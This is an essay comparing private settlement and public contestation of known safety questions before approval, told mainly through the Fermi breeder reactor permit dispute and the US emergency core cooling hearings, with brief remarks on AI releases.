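# Settling safety questions before public review or disputing them in it: nuclear power, medicines and AI

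## What can be done with a known safety question before approval

Nuclear reactors, medicines and some other dangerous technologies need official approval before a company may operate or sell them. The applicant, which is the company or agency seeking approval, tests its product and gives the results to a regulator. The tests usually reveal problems, such as a cracked weld or an unexpected side effect, and someone has to decide how to handle them before approval. Under prior resolution, the applicant and the regulator settle the known safety questions between themselves before a public review opens. Under open contestation, unsettled questions go into the public review, where outsiders can give evidence and challenge the applicant's evidence. Most real systems mix the two. American officials, utilities and protesters have fought over the right mixture for nuclear plants since the 1950s, and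 most of the vocabulary comes from their dispute.

### The steps of an approval

A US reactor traditionally needed a construction permit before it was built and an operating licence before it ran. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes this sequence. The NRC took over licensing from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1975. Other industries follow a broadly similar order, though many do not include a hearing.

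According to the NRC's *Environmental Considerations in the Licensing Process*, a company can discuss complex technical issues with the agency's staff, and clear up questions about the rules, before it applies. It then submits a Safety Analysis Report, which covers the design, the site, hypothetical accidents and the features meant to prevent them or limit their effects. Regulators in Britain and elsewhere ask for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

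NRC staff first check only whether the application is complete enough to review. If it is, the NRC announces the application and puts the documents in a public database, so people outside the agency can read about the plant before the NRC has judged it.

The regulator's staff then review the application, and this review settles most known questions. The agency's engineers examine the site, the design, the plant's response to accidents and the emergency plans. They send the applicant questions, and the applicant replies with more analysis or a changed design. The economist Linda Cohen reported in *Innovation and Atomic Energy* (1979) that, up to 1978, the NRC had required design changes in every construction permit application that came through this review. The staff write up their conclusions in a Safety Evaluation Report. A separate panel of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards,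 gives its own advice. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) describes a rule that would cut the committee's work to the statutory minimum from February 2027.

The hearing comes next, usually before a three-member licensing board of one lawyer and two technical experts. The law requires a hearing before the NRC issues a construction permit, even if nobody objects. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) explains that the Commission has historically used these mandatory hearings, held at the end of a case, to check its staff's work. A contested hearing takes place only if an outside person, group or government asks for one and the board admits it as a party, called an intervenor. According to the NRC, a petitioner needs standing (an interest that the licence may affect) and at least one admissible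 contention, which is a specific objection that it asks the board to hear. Other members of the public may put a statement on the record, but nobody has to answer it.

Boards screen contentions strictly. Opponents of Duke Power's McGuire plant listed 223 issues in their petition, and the board admitted about a dozen. Evidence on admitted contentions generally had to wait until the staff had finished their review, according to the NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026). The agency has abolished that wait for cases opening from 3 December 2026.

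After the hearing the board decides, and the losing side can appeal within the agency and then to a federal court. If the plant is approved, the company builds it under the permit. The staff then review the final design for the operating licence, including anything the permit left open. Since 1962 this stage has had a public hearing only on request. The NRC can still order changes to a finished plant, but by 1978 it had ordered only two major ones across the industry, for emergency cooling and fire protection.

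### One failed pump under three procedures

A hypothetical reactor has a backup pump that should push water into the core if the main pumps stop. In a factory test, the backup pump delivers less water than the design requires.

Suppose the applicant must settle known problems before public review. When a pump fails a test, the applicant reports the failure to the regulator's staff, who hold up the application until a replacement passes. The public review opens months later on a design with a working pump, and a resident who reads the file finds one line recording that the staff consider the matter closed. The regulator may have resolved the question well, but the resident cannot challenge the second test, even if its conditions were nothing like those of a real accident.

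Now suppose the failed test is raised in an open hearing. A residents' group becomes an intervenor and files a contention that the pump cannot cool the core. Its engineer gives evidence, and its lawyer cross-examines the manufacturer. The board may order a new pump. Or it may accept the applicant's calculation that less water is enough, in which case the plant starts up with the pump that failed. The hearing lets the residents argue their case before a board that can refuse the licence, but it does not guarantee a repair.

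Finally, suppose the regulator publishes the test result, grants the construction permit and tells the applicant to produce a working pump before operation. Anyone can then read about the failure, but it hasn't been fixed, and if the rules keep the pump out of the permit hearing, nobody can dispute it there.

Disclosure means that someone outside the applicant receives the information. Resolution means that the regulator accepts an answer. Contestation means that an outsider can challenge the answer in front of someone with the power to reject it. Any of these can happen without the others. Pre-release safety disclosure may go to a regulator, to a few chosen outsiders or to everyone.

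US regulators have commonly approved nuclear plants while deferring a known safety question. An NRC rule let the agency grant a construction permit before it had resolved every safety issue, and the Supreme Court accepted the practice in 1961. The reasoning was that reactors were still experimental, so a builder should be able to improve the design during construction. Cohen pointed out that the applicant then faced a further public hearing at the operating stage, with unpredictable delays. Deferral also works against safety, because by then the owner has paid for most of a power station and every remaining fix looks expensive.

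A board could also send a question elsewhere. If a problem was common to many plants, the NRC could call it a generic issue and handle it outside individual licensing cases. This made sense if, say, forty reactors shared a pump, but each reactor could then get its permit while the inquiry was still going on.

### The case for settling questions first

In the two-step system, people at the construction permit hearing were usually arguing about an unfinished design. In 1989 the NRC added another route, called Part 52, under which it can certify a standard design in advance. The applicant has to submit an essentially complete design, with enough information for the NRC to reach a final conclusion on all the safety questions it raises. A company that later applies to build that design can rely on the certificate, and opponents cannot reopen the certified issues in its case. This finality also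 binds the NRC, which may change a certified design only if the design broke the regulations in force when it was certified, or if adequate protection of the public requires the change. The public may comment on a certification before the NRC adopts it, so safety questions can be settled early without being settled in secret.

Industry usually argues that licensing takes too long. The average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months for applications filed in 1966 to 37.7 months for those filed in 1970, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a month's delay cost $3.6 million. In the late 1970s, Rowden complained in *Licensing of Nuclear Power Plants* that zeal for procedure too often overwhelmed substance. The law firm Orrick makes a similar complaint in *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), describing long litigation over issues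 with little bearing on safety.

The evidence that opponents' tactics caused the delays is weak. Cohen fitted a linear model to the months between application and permit for a sample of 116 reactor units whose owners applied between 1966 and 1974. The model had separate terms for the year and for each type of issue in the case. A 1966 application without intervenors had an expected wait of 15.1 months. Objections about accidents were associated with 11.2 extra months, and objections about quality assurance, evacuation or security plans with 7.1. Procedural complaints, the supposed delaying tactic, were associated with 3.7 fewer months, but the standard error was 2.9, so this is hard to distinguish from no effect. Cohen concluded that delay came mainly from the NRC's staff working through substantive questions.

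The sample was small, and Cohen warned against relying on the exact sizes of the estimated effects. The model also cannot separate delays caused by intervenors from delays at plants that worried both the intervenors and the staff. Intervention also affected uncontested cases. No private group contested the Tennessee Valley Authority's 1974 Hartsville application, yet government auditors found about seven months of unnecessary delay. Much of the delay came from slow paperwork, but about three months came from a halt in permits after court rulings that grew out of interventions elsewhere. Still, Gilinsky (2008), a former NRC commissioner, found it hard to name plants that frivolous hearings had delayed.

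To an outsider, a better argument concerns who is competent to decide. In 1962 a Senate subcommittee doubted that a process resembling a lawsuit was the right way to license reactors. *Re-Examination of the NRC Hearing Process* (Cyr, 1999), a paper by the agency's general counsel, added that fairness rules often barred commissioners judging a contested case from consulting the staff who knew most about the disputed point, because those staff had helped prepare one side's position. The most formal kind of hearing could therefore cut commissioners off from their own experts. But Cyr did not expect informal hearings to shorten cases greatly, since cases ran long mainly because the subject was technical and the parties disagreed widely.

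Information that would help a saboteur, such as a plant's security plan, is also hard to examine in a public hearing, but a regulator can examine it in private. Keeping it secret makes objections harder to write, though. According to the NRC, a licensing board extended the deadline for hearing requests in the McGuire and Catawba case shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because security information was unavailable.

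### The case for arguing them in public

A regulator and an applicant who negotiate in private may both want the plant built. The AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Cyr cites a 1961 study which concluded that formal hearings developed partly to address the fear that promotion would bias the agency's safety judgements. The hearings did not make the AEC neutral. Green (1972), in *Nuclear Power Licensing and Regulation*, observed that the AEC and the applicant were typically allied against public groups at hearings. Such an alliance is likely when staff accept a design before the hearing, because they then arrive to defend their own conclusion.

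Outsiders may also notice problems that insiders miss. *Comments on NRC Public Participation Process* (2013), a letter to the NRC from a lawyer who had represented intervenors for more than thirty years, collects statements supporting this. Members of an AEC appeal board wrote in 1974 that intervenors had been the first to raise many of the substantial safety and environmental issues before the boards. B. Paul Cotter, the NRC's chief licensing judge, wrote in 1981 that staff and applicants prepare their reports more carefully when the public will examine them. His former deputy Frederick Shon compared intervenors to a policeman on the beat, whose value is not reflected in the number of arrests. All of these people ran hearings, which gave them some reason to view hearings favorably.

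In Cohen's tally, boards ruled against intervenors on most issues of substance. They ruled that none of the 18 issues about accidents belonged in an individual case, usually because the issue was generic. Cohen judged the direct effect on the design of the plant under review to be negligible. The indirect effects may have been larger. Repeated objections to emergency cooling systems contributed to rules that then covered every commercial reactor, and the staff may have prepared more thoroughly when they expected opposition. So any benefit of a hearing mostly lies outside the verdict, where it is difficult to measure.

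Contesting a permit is also expensive, so the right to do so is of little use to people who cannot afford it. One estimate put the cost of full participation in a case at hundreds of thousands of dollars. In a 1974 case over Duke Power's Catawba plant, a citizens' group without proper legal advice agreed to a shortened hearing, misunderstood a rule about which documents the board could accept, and lost the chance to present its evidence on radiation.

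The argument about reopening seems the most solid of the three because it rests on the rules. The lawyer's *Comments on NRC Public Participation Process* notes that a licensing case is the only proceeding in which the applicant or the staff must prove that the application meets the law. The Atomic Energy Act gives citizens no right to sue a plant owner who later breaks the NRC's regulations. Under Part 52, the last hearing before a reactor receives fuel covers only whether the plant meets criteria that the NRC set years earlier. If those criteria were wrong, someone needed to say so early, and a private settlement gives outsiders no chance to do that.

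### Questions to ask of each case

The same five questions apply to a reactor permit from 1956, a rejected drug and an AI release. What did the applicant disclose? When did the applicant disclose it, and to whom? Who could dispute it? Could an unresolved safety question stop the approval? What happened afterwards?

The fourth needs a practical answer as well as a legal one. US boards had the power to refuse a reactor licence, but the Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS), which campaigns against nuclear power, knows of no case in which the NRC refused one to a utility that completed its reactor. NIRS says that in a few cases the hearings exposed flaws and the utility cancelled the plant because it did not want to pay for the safety work.

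AI differs because there is usually no licence or hearing, so the developer mostly decides what to fix, what to publish and when to release, although the US government cleared some models in private in 2026. Models also change within months, so an answer that was right for one version may be out of date before an outside review could finish.

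## The Fermi reactor: a permit granted while safety questions were open, 1956–1966

In January 1956 a consortium called the Power Reactor Development Company (PRDC) asked the AEC for a permit to build a nuclear power station on the shore of Lake Erie, about thirty miles from both Detroit and Toledo. Walker Cisler, president of the utility Detroit Edison, ran the consortium, which named the plant after the physicist Enrico Fermi. The fight over this permit led to both the Supreme Court ruling that allowed the AEC to defer safety questions and the law that opened reactor licensing to the public. Mazuzan and Walker reconstruct the case from the AEC's records in *Controlling the Atom* (1984).

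The plant was to be a fast breeder, a reactor that can make more fuel than it uses. It runs on fast neutrons, whereas ordinary reactors use water or another material to slow the neutrons that split uranium atoms. Spare neutrons turn a surrounding blanket of uranium-238 into plutonium, which can be used as fuel. PRDC planned to cool the reactor with liquid sodium, which carries heat well but can burn or explode on contact with air or water.

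Nobody had run a fast reactor of this size. The AEC had a small one in Idaho, the Experimental Breeder Reactor-I, whose core had partly melted in a two-second incident during a test in November 1955. In some conditions that reactor became more reactive as it grew hotter, so extra heat caused more fission, which produced more heat. The scientists knew that the test might melt fuel and had planned a quick shutdown, but the operator misunderstood an order and used a slower method.

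### The committee's letter

PRDC had been working through design and safety problems with the AEC's staff since late 1954, as applicants usually did. It also had to satisfy the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, then a part-time group of outside experts with no standing in law. The committee met PRDC on 3 June 1956 and sent the AEC a letter dated 6 June.

The committee wrote in its letter that no known facts or calculations showed the reactor to be unsafe at the site. But it found "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that the reactor could run there without danger to the public. It wanted a clear demonstration that the Idaho reactor's instability could not occur in the new design. It also wanted evidence that the containment building would survive a meltdown, and that falling pieces of the core could not form a critical mass, meaning enough fuel close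 enough together to restart the chain reaction. It pressed the AEC to give more weight to a larger test reactor, the nearest thing to a prototype. The committee thought it "impossible to say" whether, even with more research, these questions would be answered before PRDC's planned start in 1959 or 1960.

Its members were not equally worried. Harvey Brooks, the Harvard engineer who led the subcommittee on fast reactors, was about 95% confident that the experiments would give the needed assurance, and he put some colleagues' confidence as low as 50%. Yet Brooks also made what looks in hindsight like the best argument for caution. He wrote that experiments can answer the questions engineers have thought to ask, but that new technology also brings surprises, often in "matters of apparently trivial detail", and a prototype would reveal some of them.

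In July PRDC amended its application to promise many of the tests the committee wanted. Harold Price, the AEC's head of licensing, told the commissioners that everyone agreed on the known problems and differed only in how optimistic they were about solving them. His staff recommended a permit on the condition that PRDC solve the problems before the plant ran. The commissioners approved it by three votes to one on 1 August, with Thomas Murray against. Commissioner Harold Vance conceded that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit before an applicant had met reasonable safety requirements, but argued that waiting could delay an important programme. PRDC had chosen 8 August for its ground-breaking ceremony before the safety committee met, and the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, had told Congress in June that he would attend.

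The AEC did not simply overrule its experts, though. Their letter dealt mainly with whether the reactor could run safely, and Brooks said he did not know whether the AEC should let PRDC build it. A week after the vote, the committee's chairman, Rogers McCullough, told the other members that the AEC had not gone against their advice, and called the outcome "temporarily a happy solution".

### Who could read the letter

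The letter became known because Murray wanted more money for research. On 29 June he read its conclusions to a House appropriations subcommittee, and the same day he told Senator Clinton Anderson about the letter. Anderson chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, through which Congress oversaw the AEC. When he asked for the full text, the AEC sent it with a request to keep it "administratively confidential", and the Joint Committee returned it. The governor of Michigan, G. Mennen Williams, also asked for the text, but the AEC refused.

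The commissioners argued that advisers would speak less frankly if outsiders could read their advice, and some officials feared that the letter would mislead people who had not followed the discussions behind it. In October, after unions had challenged the permit, the commissioners learned that the applicant, PRDC, had had a copy from Price since mid-June, while the state's governor still had no access to the letter. They could no longer justify secrecy, so they released the letter and admitted a mistake.

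McCullough's satisfaction with the permit suggests that the letter on its own made the disagreement look sharper than it was. But the AEC could have corrected that by publishing its staff's reply with it. The worry about frankness is harder to judge. Four committee members later testified in public, under cross-examination by the unions' lawyer, and all four stood by the letter. They had agreed to it in private, however, so their testimony doesn't show what they would have written for publication.

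### A hearing after the decision

The AEC's rules let it announce a proposed permit and invite requests for a hearing, hold a hearing on its own initiative, or issue the permit first and allow thirty days for objections. It issued PRDC's permit first, as it had with its two earlier power reactor permits. Three unions with many members around Detroit and Toledo petitioned on 31 August 1956. They supported nuclear power but wanted a bigger role for publicly owned utilities, and Anderson had personally suggested to Walter Reuther, the head of the car workers' union, that his union intervene. Their motives were therefore partly political, but that is little evidence about the quality of their objections.

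The case that followed was the first public proceeding to examine the safety of an American nuclear plant. It ran from January to August 1957 and filled almost 4,000 pages of transcript. Hans Bethe, a physicist advising PRDC, testified that tests at low power would reveal an instability before it became dangerous. Manson Benedict, one of the more cautious members of the safety committee, agreed with the principle but wanted the AEC to find the cause of the Idaho instability before anyone tried the tests in Michigan. The unions also requested 73 documents, and in response the AEC declassified all or part of 58 of them.

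Still, the unions were at a disadvantage. The AEC refused to suspend the permit, so PRDC kept building. Price had warned the agency's consultants that appearing voluntarily might break conflict-of-interest laws. The AEC narrowed that warning only after the hearing had started, and no nuclear expert volunteered to testify for the unions. Midway through the hearing, the AEC signed a contract to give PRDC up to $4.45 million in research and other help, while it was supposed to be deciding whether PRDC should keep its permit. It reaffirmed the permit in December 1958 and again, finally, in May 1959.

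### What Congress changed in 1957

Anderson acted before that decision. The nuclear industry badly wanted the Price-Anderson bill, under which the government would cover accident claims beyond what private insurers would pay. Anderson added three licensing changes to the bill. The AEC opposed them but accepted them because it wanted the insurance. President Eisenhower signed the bill in September 1957.

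The first change established the safety committee in law and required it to review every application for a power or test reactor. At the time of the Fermi case, the committee was a body the AEC had created itself, and the agency could treat its advice as an internal document. The AEC had also moved towards permits for two small reactors in December 1956 without sending either application to the committee.

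Congress also required the committee's reports to be public, so neither a governor nor a union would again have to rely on a dissenting commissioner to learn of the experts' doubts. And it made a hearing compulsory for every reactor application. The Fermi hearing had happened only because the unions asked for one, and by then the AEC had already issued the permit. A hearing before the decision gives objectors a better chance of changing it. (In 2026 the NRC moved to narrow both the committee's reviews and the compulsory hearings.)

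The law left the AEC free to disregard the committee. Representative Chet Holifield proposed that an adverse report should block a licence, but the House overwhelmingly rejected the idea. Under the new rules, the AEC could therefore still have granted the Fermi permit after the same letter, but it would have had to do so publicly.

### The unions' case in the Supreme Court

The unions challenged the permit in court, arguing that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the same finding of safety before construction as before operation. The AEC's regulation required "reasonable assurance" that a plant of the general type proposed could run at the site without undue risk. In its final decision the AEC had found such assurance "for the purposes of this provisional construction permit", and the unions said this wording weakened the safety finding. They also warned that a company that had spent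 heavily on a reactor would create irresistible pressure to let it run. In 1960 a federal appeals court agreed with their reading of the law, by two votes to one, and held the permit illegal.

In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling by seven votes to two. Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, read the Act as treating the construction permit and the operating licence as separate steps. The AEC had to make some finding about safety before granting the permit, but its regulation allowed it to wait until the licensing stage to make a definitive one. Brennan thought this sensible, since builders might solve a problem during construction. Congress had known of the practice and had not changed it. The Court also would not assume that the AEC would abuse its powers when deciding whether to license operation.

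Dissenting in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union*, Justice William Douglas, joined by Hugo Black, replied that once a company has invested millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". He attributed this both to the desire to rescue the investment and to an agency's reluctance to see a plant it had approved turn out to be useless.

The evidence for the majority's argument from the silence of Congress is mixed. Mazuzan and Walker report that Anderson had already complained to the government's lawyer, Archibald Cox, that the Joint Committee had held back its criticism because the case was in court. But Congress had rewritten the licensing rules in 1957, with the recent Fermi dispute in mind, and kept the two-step process.

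Brennan's practical point is stronger. Some of the evidence the safety committee wanted could come only from a finished reactor, since the committee had asked for a gradual start-up to collect data. Taken literally, a rule that the applicant must prove everything before building would prevent any new kind of reactor. The most cautious committee members' answer was to build a full-scale prototype somewhere remote, where the AEC could have learned from a working reactor without putting it thirty miles from Detroit.

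Douglas's argument holds even for an honest regulator. Suppose a plant costs $40 million to build and will produce $60 million of benefits. Before construction, the project is worth $20 million, so a regulator who values the accident risk at $30 million should refuse it. After construction, the $40 million is already spent, so running the plant is worth $60 million and the same risk looks acceptable. The AEC replied that the legal test was whether the public had adequate protection, and that PRDC was gambling its own money "with its eyes wide open". That is a good legal answer, but "adequate" leaves plenty of room for judgement. Cox, who won the case, acknowledged to Anderson that the AEC could make safety mistakes "which no one else can correct".

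PRDC had estimated the plant's cost at $43.2 million in 1957, and *Time* later put the figure at $85 million, so the pressure Douglas described had grown. The AEC licensed the plant, but slowly. According to *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant* (Costello, 1969), the reactor first sustained a chain reaction in August 1963 and stayed below one megawatt of heat until late December 1965. Its operators then raised it in steps to 100 megawatts by July 1966. This is roughly the gradual start-up that the committee had asked for. The AEC may have resisted the pressure, or it may never have met a problem serious enough to test whether it would.

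### The loose plates

On 5 October 1966 the operators were raising power after odd temperature readings when radiation alarms sounded, and they shut the reactor down. Two fuel assemblies had partly melted because a blockage had cut their coolant flow by 97%, according to the engineer Touran (2022).

Two of the six triangular zirconium sheets screwed to a cone-shaped structure beneath the core had come loose, though people often describe the cause as a single loose plate. Engineers removed the first sheet in March 1968 and found the second that November, after draining the sodium. Costello judged the second the likelier cause because it had a broad flat surface. How it came off is less clear. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof* reports a theory that the flowing sodium tore the sheets from their screws, but the second sheet was bent the opposite way from what Costello would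 have expected if the flow had pulled its bottom edge free first.

The zirconium sheets were a safety feature. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents* explains that they protected the cone from the heat of molten fuel, and that the cone was supposed to spread the fuel out so that it was less likely to form a critical mass. The committee had raised this danger in its 1956 letter, but that does not prove it asked for the sheets. According to Touran, PRDC's builders installed them in 1959, three years after the permit and two years after the hearing closed.

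The accident therefore gives little support to either side's predictions in 1956. The fuel melted because of a blockage, not the instability that had worried the committee. The damage stopped at two assemblies, so the accident did not test the containment against the kind of meltdown the experts had argued about. A tougher hearing in 1956 could not have examined the sheets, because nobody had installed them yet. The AEC's later review could have, but the AEC licensed the reactor with the sheets in place, which weakens the case for relying on the second stage to catch what the first leaves open. Brooks's warning about trivial details holds up best, but a prototype would have revealed this fault only if it had carried the same sheets and run long enough for one to come loose.

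## The emergency cooling hearings: one disputed issue argued in public, 1972–1973

The Fermi dispute concerned one unusual reactor, but by 1971 American utilities were building dozens of plants cooled by ordinary water, and any doubt about emergency cooling at one plant applied to nearly all of them. Opponents raised the issue in case after case until the AEC moved the argument into a single national hearing, which opened in January 1972.

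### What happens after a pipe break

The core of a large water-cooled reactor holds about a hundred tons of uranium fuel in tens of thousands of long, thin rods. Each rod has a metal skin, or cladding, of zirconium alloy, which stays near 600°F as long as water flows past it. If a large pipe breaks, the water escapes. The chain reaction stops without water to slow the neutrons, but the radioactive material already in the fuel gives off enough heat to melt the core. The emergency core cooling system uses tanks, pumps and pipes to cover the fuel with water again. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, an account sympathetic to the opponents, puts the time available for this at a minute or so.

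The cladding can fail before anything melts. Hot zirconium reacts with steam and turns brittle, so it may shatter when the emergency water arrives. It may also swell and close the gaps between the rods. The AEC therefore limited the cladding's temperature and oxidation. *Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis Evolution* describes these limits as surrogates for keeping the core in a shape that water could cool.

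Nobody had tried a full-size emergency cooling system in a real accident. In November and December 1970, an AEC contractor in Idaho ran four small tests on an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power plant. The researchers let the cooling water escape through a break and injected emergency water. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water's path, and about 90% of it left through the break without reaching the core. Walker (1992) cautions in *Containing the Atom* that the model had a single coolant loop while power plants had two to four, which would have given the water other routes to the fuel. The results surprised the researchers, which cast doubt on engineers' methods for predicting how emergency cooling would behave, but they did not show that a real system would fail.

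Scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee also found that the cladding could swell by more than 100%, whereas industry tests had suggested 60% at most. Manufacturers maintained that it would survive up to 2,700°F, but at Oak Ridge it became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, or thirty-five minutes at 1,950°F.

The AEC at first withheld the results even from the congressional Joint Committee, but word spread, and the *Washington Post* reported the Idaho tests on its front page on 26 May 1971. On 29 June the AEC published "interim acceptance criteria" for emergency cooling, without a hearing and before its own task force had finished studying the problem. Walker attributes the hurry mainly to politics. More than fifty plant applications were under review, some regions were short of electricity, and the AEC wanted to reassure its licensing boards.

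Under the interim criteria, an applicant had to show by calculation that after a pipe break the cladding would never exceed 2,300°F and that no more than 1% of it would react with water or steam. The core had to cool while it still had a coolable shape and before the cladding became brittle enough to fail, and the emergency cooling system had to go on removing heat for as long as necessary. The applicant made these calculations with an "evaluation model", a computer procedure with built-in assumptions. One assumption, drawn from the Idaho tests, was that emergency water injected while the reactor was still losing pressure would bypass the core.

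### Thirty-one objections to the Pilgrim plant

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), then a small group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had meanwhile intervened against Boston Edison's Pilgrim plant at Plymouth, Massachusetts. Daniel Ford, an economics graduate in his twenties, had noticed the AEC's announcement of the case and persuaded the scientists to intervene. They filed their petition hours before the deadline.

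UCS raised 31 radiological and safety contentions. According to McGowan (1974) in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Atomic Energy Commission*, the licensing board rejected 17 of them on grounds such as irrelevance, vagueness or an obvious lack of merit. UCS dropped three, and the board set one for hearing. It classed the remaining ten as challenges to the AEC's regulations or cooling criteria.

A board could not overturn an AEC rule, but it could then refer a substantial challenge to the commissioners. The Pilgrim board planned to take evidence from 6 December 1971 on whether to refer these ten. But on 26 November the AEC announced a national rulemaking, a proceeding to decide whether to keep or change the interim criteria for every plant. The board concluded that UCS could make its case there and declined to consider the ten any further. Pilgrim received its licence on 15 September 1972,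 fifteen months before the AEC decided the rulemaking.

The outcome depended on whether an opponent objected to the plant or to the rule. McGowan, the appeals judge who wrote the opinion, illustrated the difference with an imaginary regulation which assumes that a certain design stays below 2,300°F and that cladding is safe at that temperature. An opponent can argue before the licensing board that the builder departed from the design, but arguing that the design will run hotter, or that 2,300°F is too hot, is an attack on the regulation. UCS claimed that Pilgrim's own cladding would exceed 2,300°F, but the board counted this as an attack on the rule because UCS's evidence concerned a test procedure behind General Electric's approved model. The distinction is logical, but it left intervenors with little to argue, because the AEC had built its general assumptions about emergency cooling into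 the rule.

The board narrowed even the surviving contention, which concerned the potentially explosive hydrogen produced when zirconium reacts with steam. It let UCS ask only how much hydrogen to expect if the emergency cooling worked, because it had to presume that a system meeting the criteria would work.

McGowan's court upheld the board in 1974. McGowan reasoned that intervenors could impose a moratorium on licensing if they could hold up each licence until the AEC had finished reconsidering a rule. He also cited a description of opponents in the 1971 cases repeatedly making the same attack, often without the witnesses needed to settle it.

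### The terms of the national hearing

The opponents, too, wanted a single hearing, but with conditions. Myron Cherry, a Chicago lawyer who acted for several groups, set out their offer in a letter of 9 December 1971, now in the NRC's files. They would drop their challenges to the criteria in individual cases and pool their cross-examination if they got sworn witnesses, access to documents, the power to subpoena people, and a decision based on the transcript. Cherry complained that their few technical helpers could not prepare properly while also arguing about cooling at Point Beach, Pilgrim, Shoreham and Indian Point.

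The AEC granted much of this, including questioning of witnesses and a decision on the record, but refused subpoena power. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* traces the hearing to December 1971, when the board for the Indian Point 2 reactor told the AEC that it had serious doubts about the criteria. That date is too late, because the AEC had already announced the rulemaking in November. The board's doubts may still have strengthened the opponents' position while they were bargaining over procedure.

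*Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (Ford and Kendall, 1974) lists seven main parties: the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, a group of eighteen utilities, and the Consolidated National Intervenors, a coalition of sixty citizens' groups. UCS was the coalition's technical arm. Cherry and Ford questioned the witnesses, although industry lawyers objected that Ford had never studied physics at college. Henry Kendall, an MIT physicist, did the technical analysis and later defended it through almost two weeks of cross-examination. The work cost about $200,000, a substantial part of which Ford and Kendall raised themselves.

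The Atomic Energy Commission's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (16 April 1973) reports that the hearing had taken 122 days, more than 50 of them spent on the coalition's questions, and had produced over 22,000 pages of transcript. *ECCS Integrity Questioned*, an unsigned later history, gives 135 days. The staff counted before the environmental part of the proceeding had finished, which probably explains the difference.

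The AEC excluded from the hearings what might cause a pipe to break and how likely a break was. Participants had to assume a break and discuss only whether a system meeting the criteria would control it. The staff called such limits neutral because opponents could raise an excluded subject in a licensing case or ask for another rulemaking. The coalition called the board's rulings on scope "prejudicial misconduct".

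### The government's own doubters

The AEC had presented the criteria as its considered view. Under threat of a lawsuit, it released internal memos showing that many of its own specialists disagreed. Morris Rosen, who headed the branch that assessed how these systems performed, and his deputy, Robert Colmar, had written to the task force on 1 June 1971, arguing that the computer programs were not good enough to provide a clear basis for licensing. At the hearing Rosen testified that the AEC was disregarding probably a majority of the knowledgeable people available to its staff, and Colmar called the criteria "a triumph of hope over reason". By then Rosen had lost his post and moved to an advisory job, and Colmar had asked for a transfer.

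Other doubts came out under questioning. Cherry asked whether any member of the AEC's task force could not personally support the official testimony, and Norman Lauben reluctantly raised a hand. Lauben explained that if one variable in the calculations were 20% lower, a system that met the criteria might fail to prevent a meltdown. Other witnesses said that measurements of the variable could be off by that much. The task force's chairman, Stephen Hanauer, thought the criteria cautious enough but conceded that Lauben understood that area better. P. L. Rittenhouse, an Oak Ridge metallurgist, had submitted bland written testimony. On the stand, he said that many colleagues shared his concerns, and when the questioner asked for proof, he read out 28 names.

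Milton Shaw, whose division controlled the AEC's reactor safety research, defended the criteria but could not recall any document he had consulted for his testimony. Curtis Haire, a safety manager at the Idaho laboratory, testified that Shaw's office reviewed the laboratory's reports before publication and had forced the laboratory to remove almost all discussion of what the failed tests meant for real plants. Haire later lost that job too, though his employer denied this was a reprisal.

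The regulatory staff defended their own conduct. They pointed out that they had called five witnesses from Oak Ridge and seven from the company running the Idaho laboratory, some of whom disagreed with them, and had put the views of two dissenting colleagues on the record. They estimated that the parties received well over 50,000 pages of documents. This is a fair defence of the staff, who did not control Shaw's division. Rittenhouse's list of names came out only because somebody could ask for it, but Cherry and Ford often worked from memos they already held, which suggests that access to documents mattered about as much as cross-examination.

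The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards refused to testify in person. Siess (1972), in *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing*, told the AEC's chairman that the committee would give the public its advice only in written reports representing a consensus. Four of its members had testified in the Fermi case, but this time the commissioners accepted the refusal and allowed written questions instead. The coalition sent 86 questions, of which the hearing board allowed 15 outright and 3 with conditions. The committee answered 17 of those 18 under oath in October 1972.

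In its answers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1972) agreed that nobody had measured the models' safety margin in a meaningful way. It listed thirteen aspects of the models that experiments had not yet proved to be conservative (on the safe side), including how fast water would cover the core again. In the same answer, it maintained that the AEC could handle these gaps in a way that gave reasonable assurance of safety. Because the committee answered by consensus, its answers couldn't show which members were uneasy. The opponents never got to question the three members who knew most about emergency cooling, though Hanauer admitted under cross-examination that all three had expressed concern about the criteria.

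### The final criteria

The commissioners issued their decision on 28 December 1973 and adopted most of what their staff had proposed.

| | Interim criteria, June 1971 | Final criteria, December 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cladding temperature | 2,300°F | 2,200°F |
| Oxidation at the worst point | No separate limit | 17% of the cladding's thickness |
| Share of all cladding that may react with water or steam | 1% | 1% |
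| Coolable core and long-term heat removal | Required | Required |

The oxidation limit was arguably the more important change, because oxidation builds up with time as well as heat. At Oak Ridge, cladding had turned brittle at 1,950°F if it stayed there long enough, and a limit on peak temperature alone would not prevent that. More than thirty years later, a speaker at a Nuclear Regulatory Commission meeting said the agency still relied mainly on "the famed 2200, 17 percent values".

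Applicants' calculations now also had to allow for cladding that swelled and burst. A more realistic calculation had to replace a fixed factor of 0.8, which related the average flow of water through the core to the flow in its hottest channel. The safety committee had agreed that the factor was arbitrary when the coalition asked about it. But the staff had signalled their main changes in testimony filed that same month, so the committee's answer may not have caused this change.

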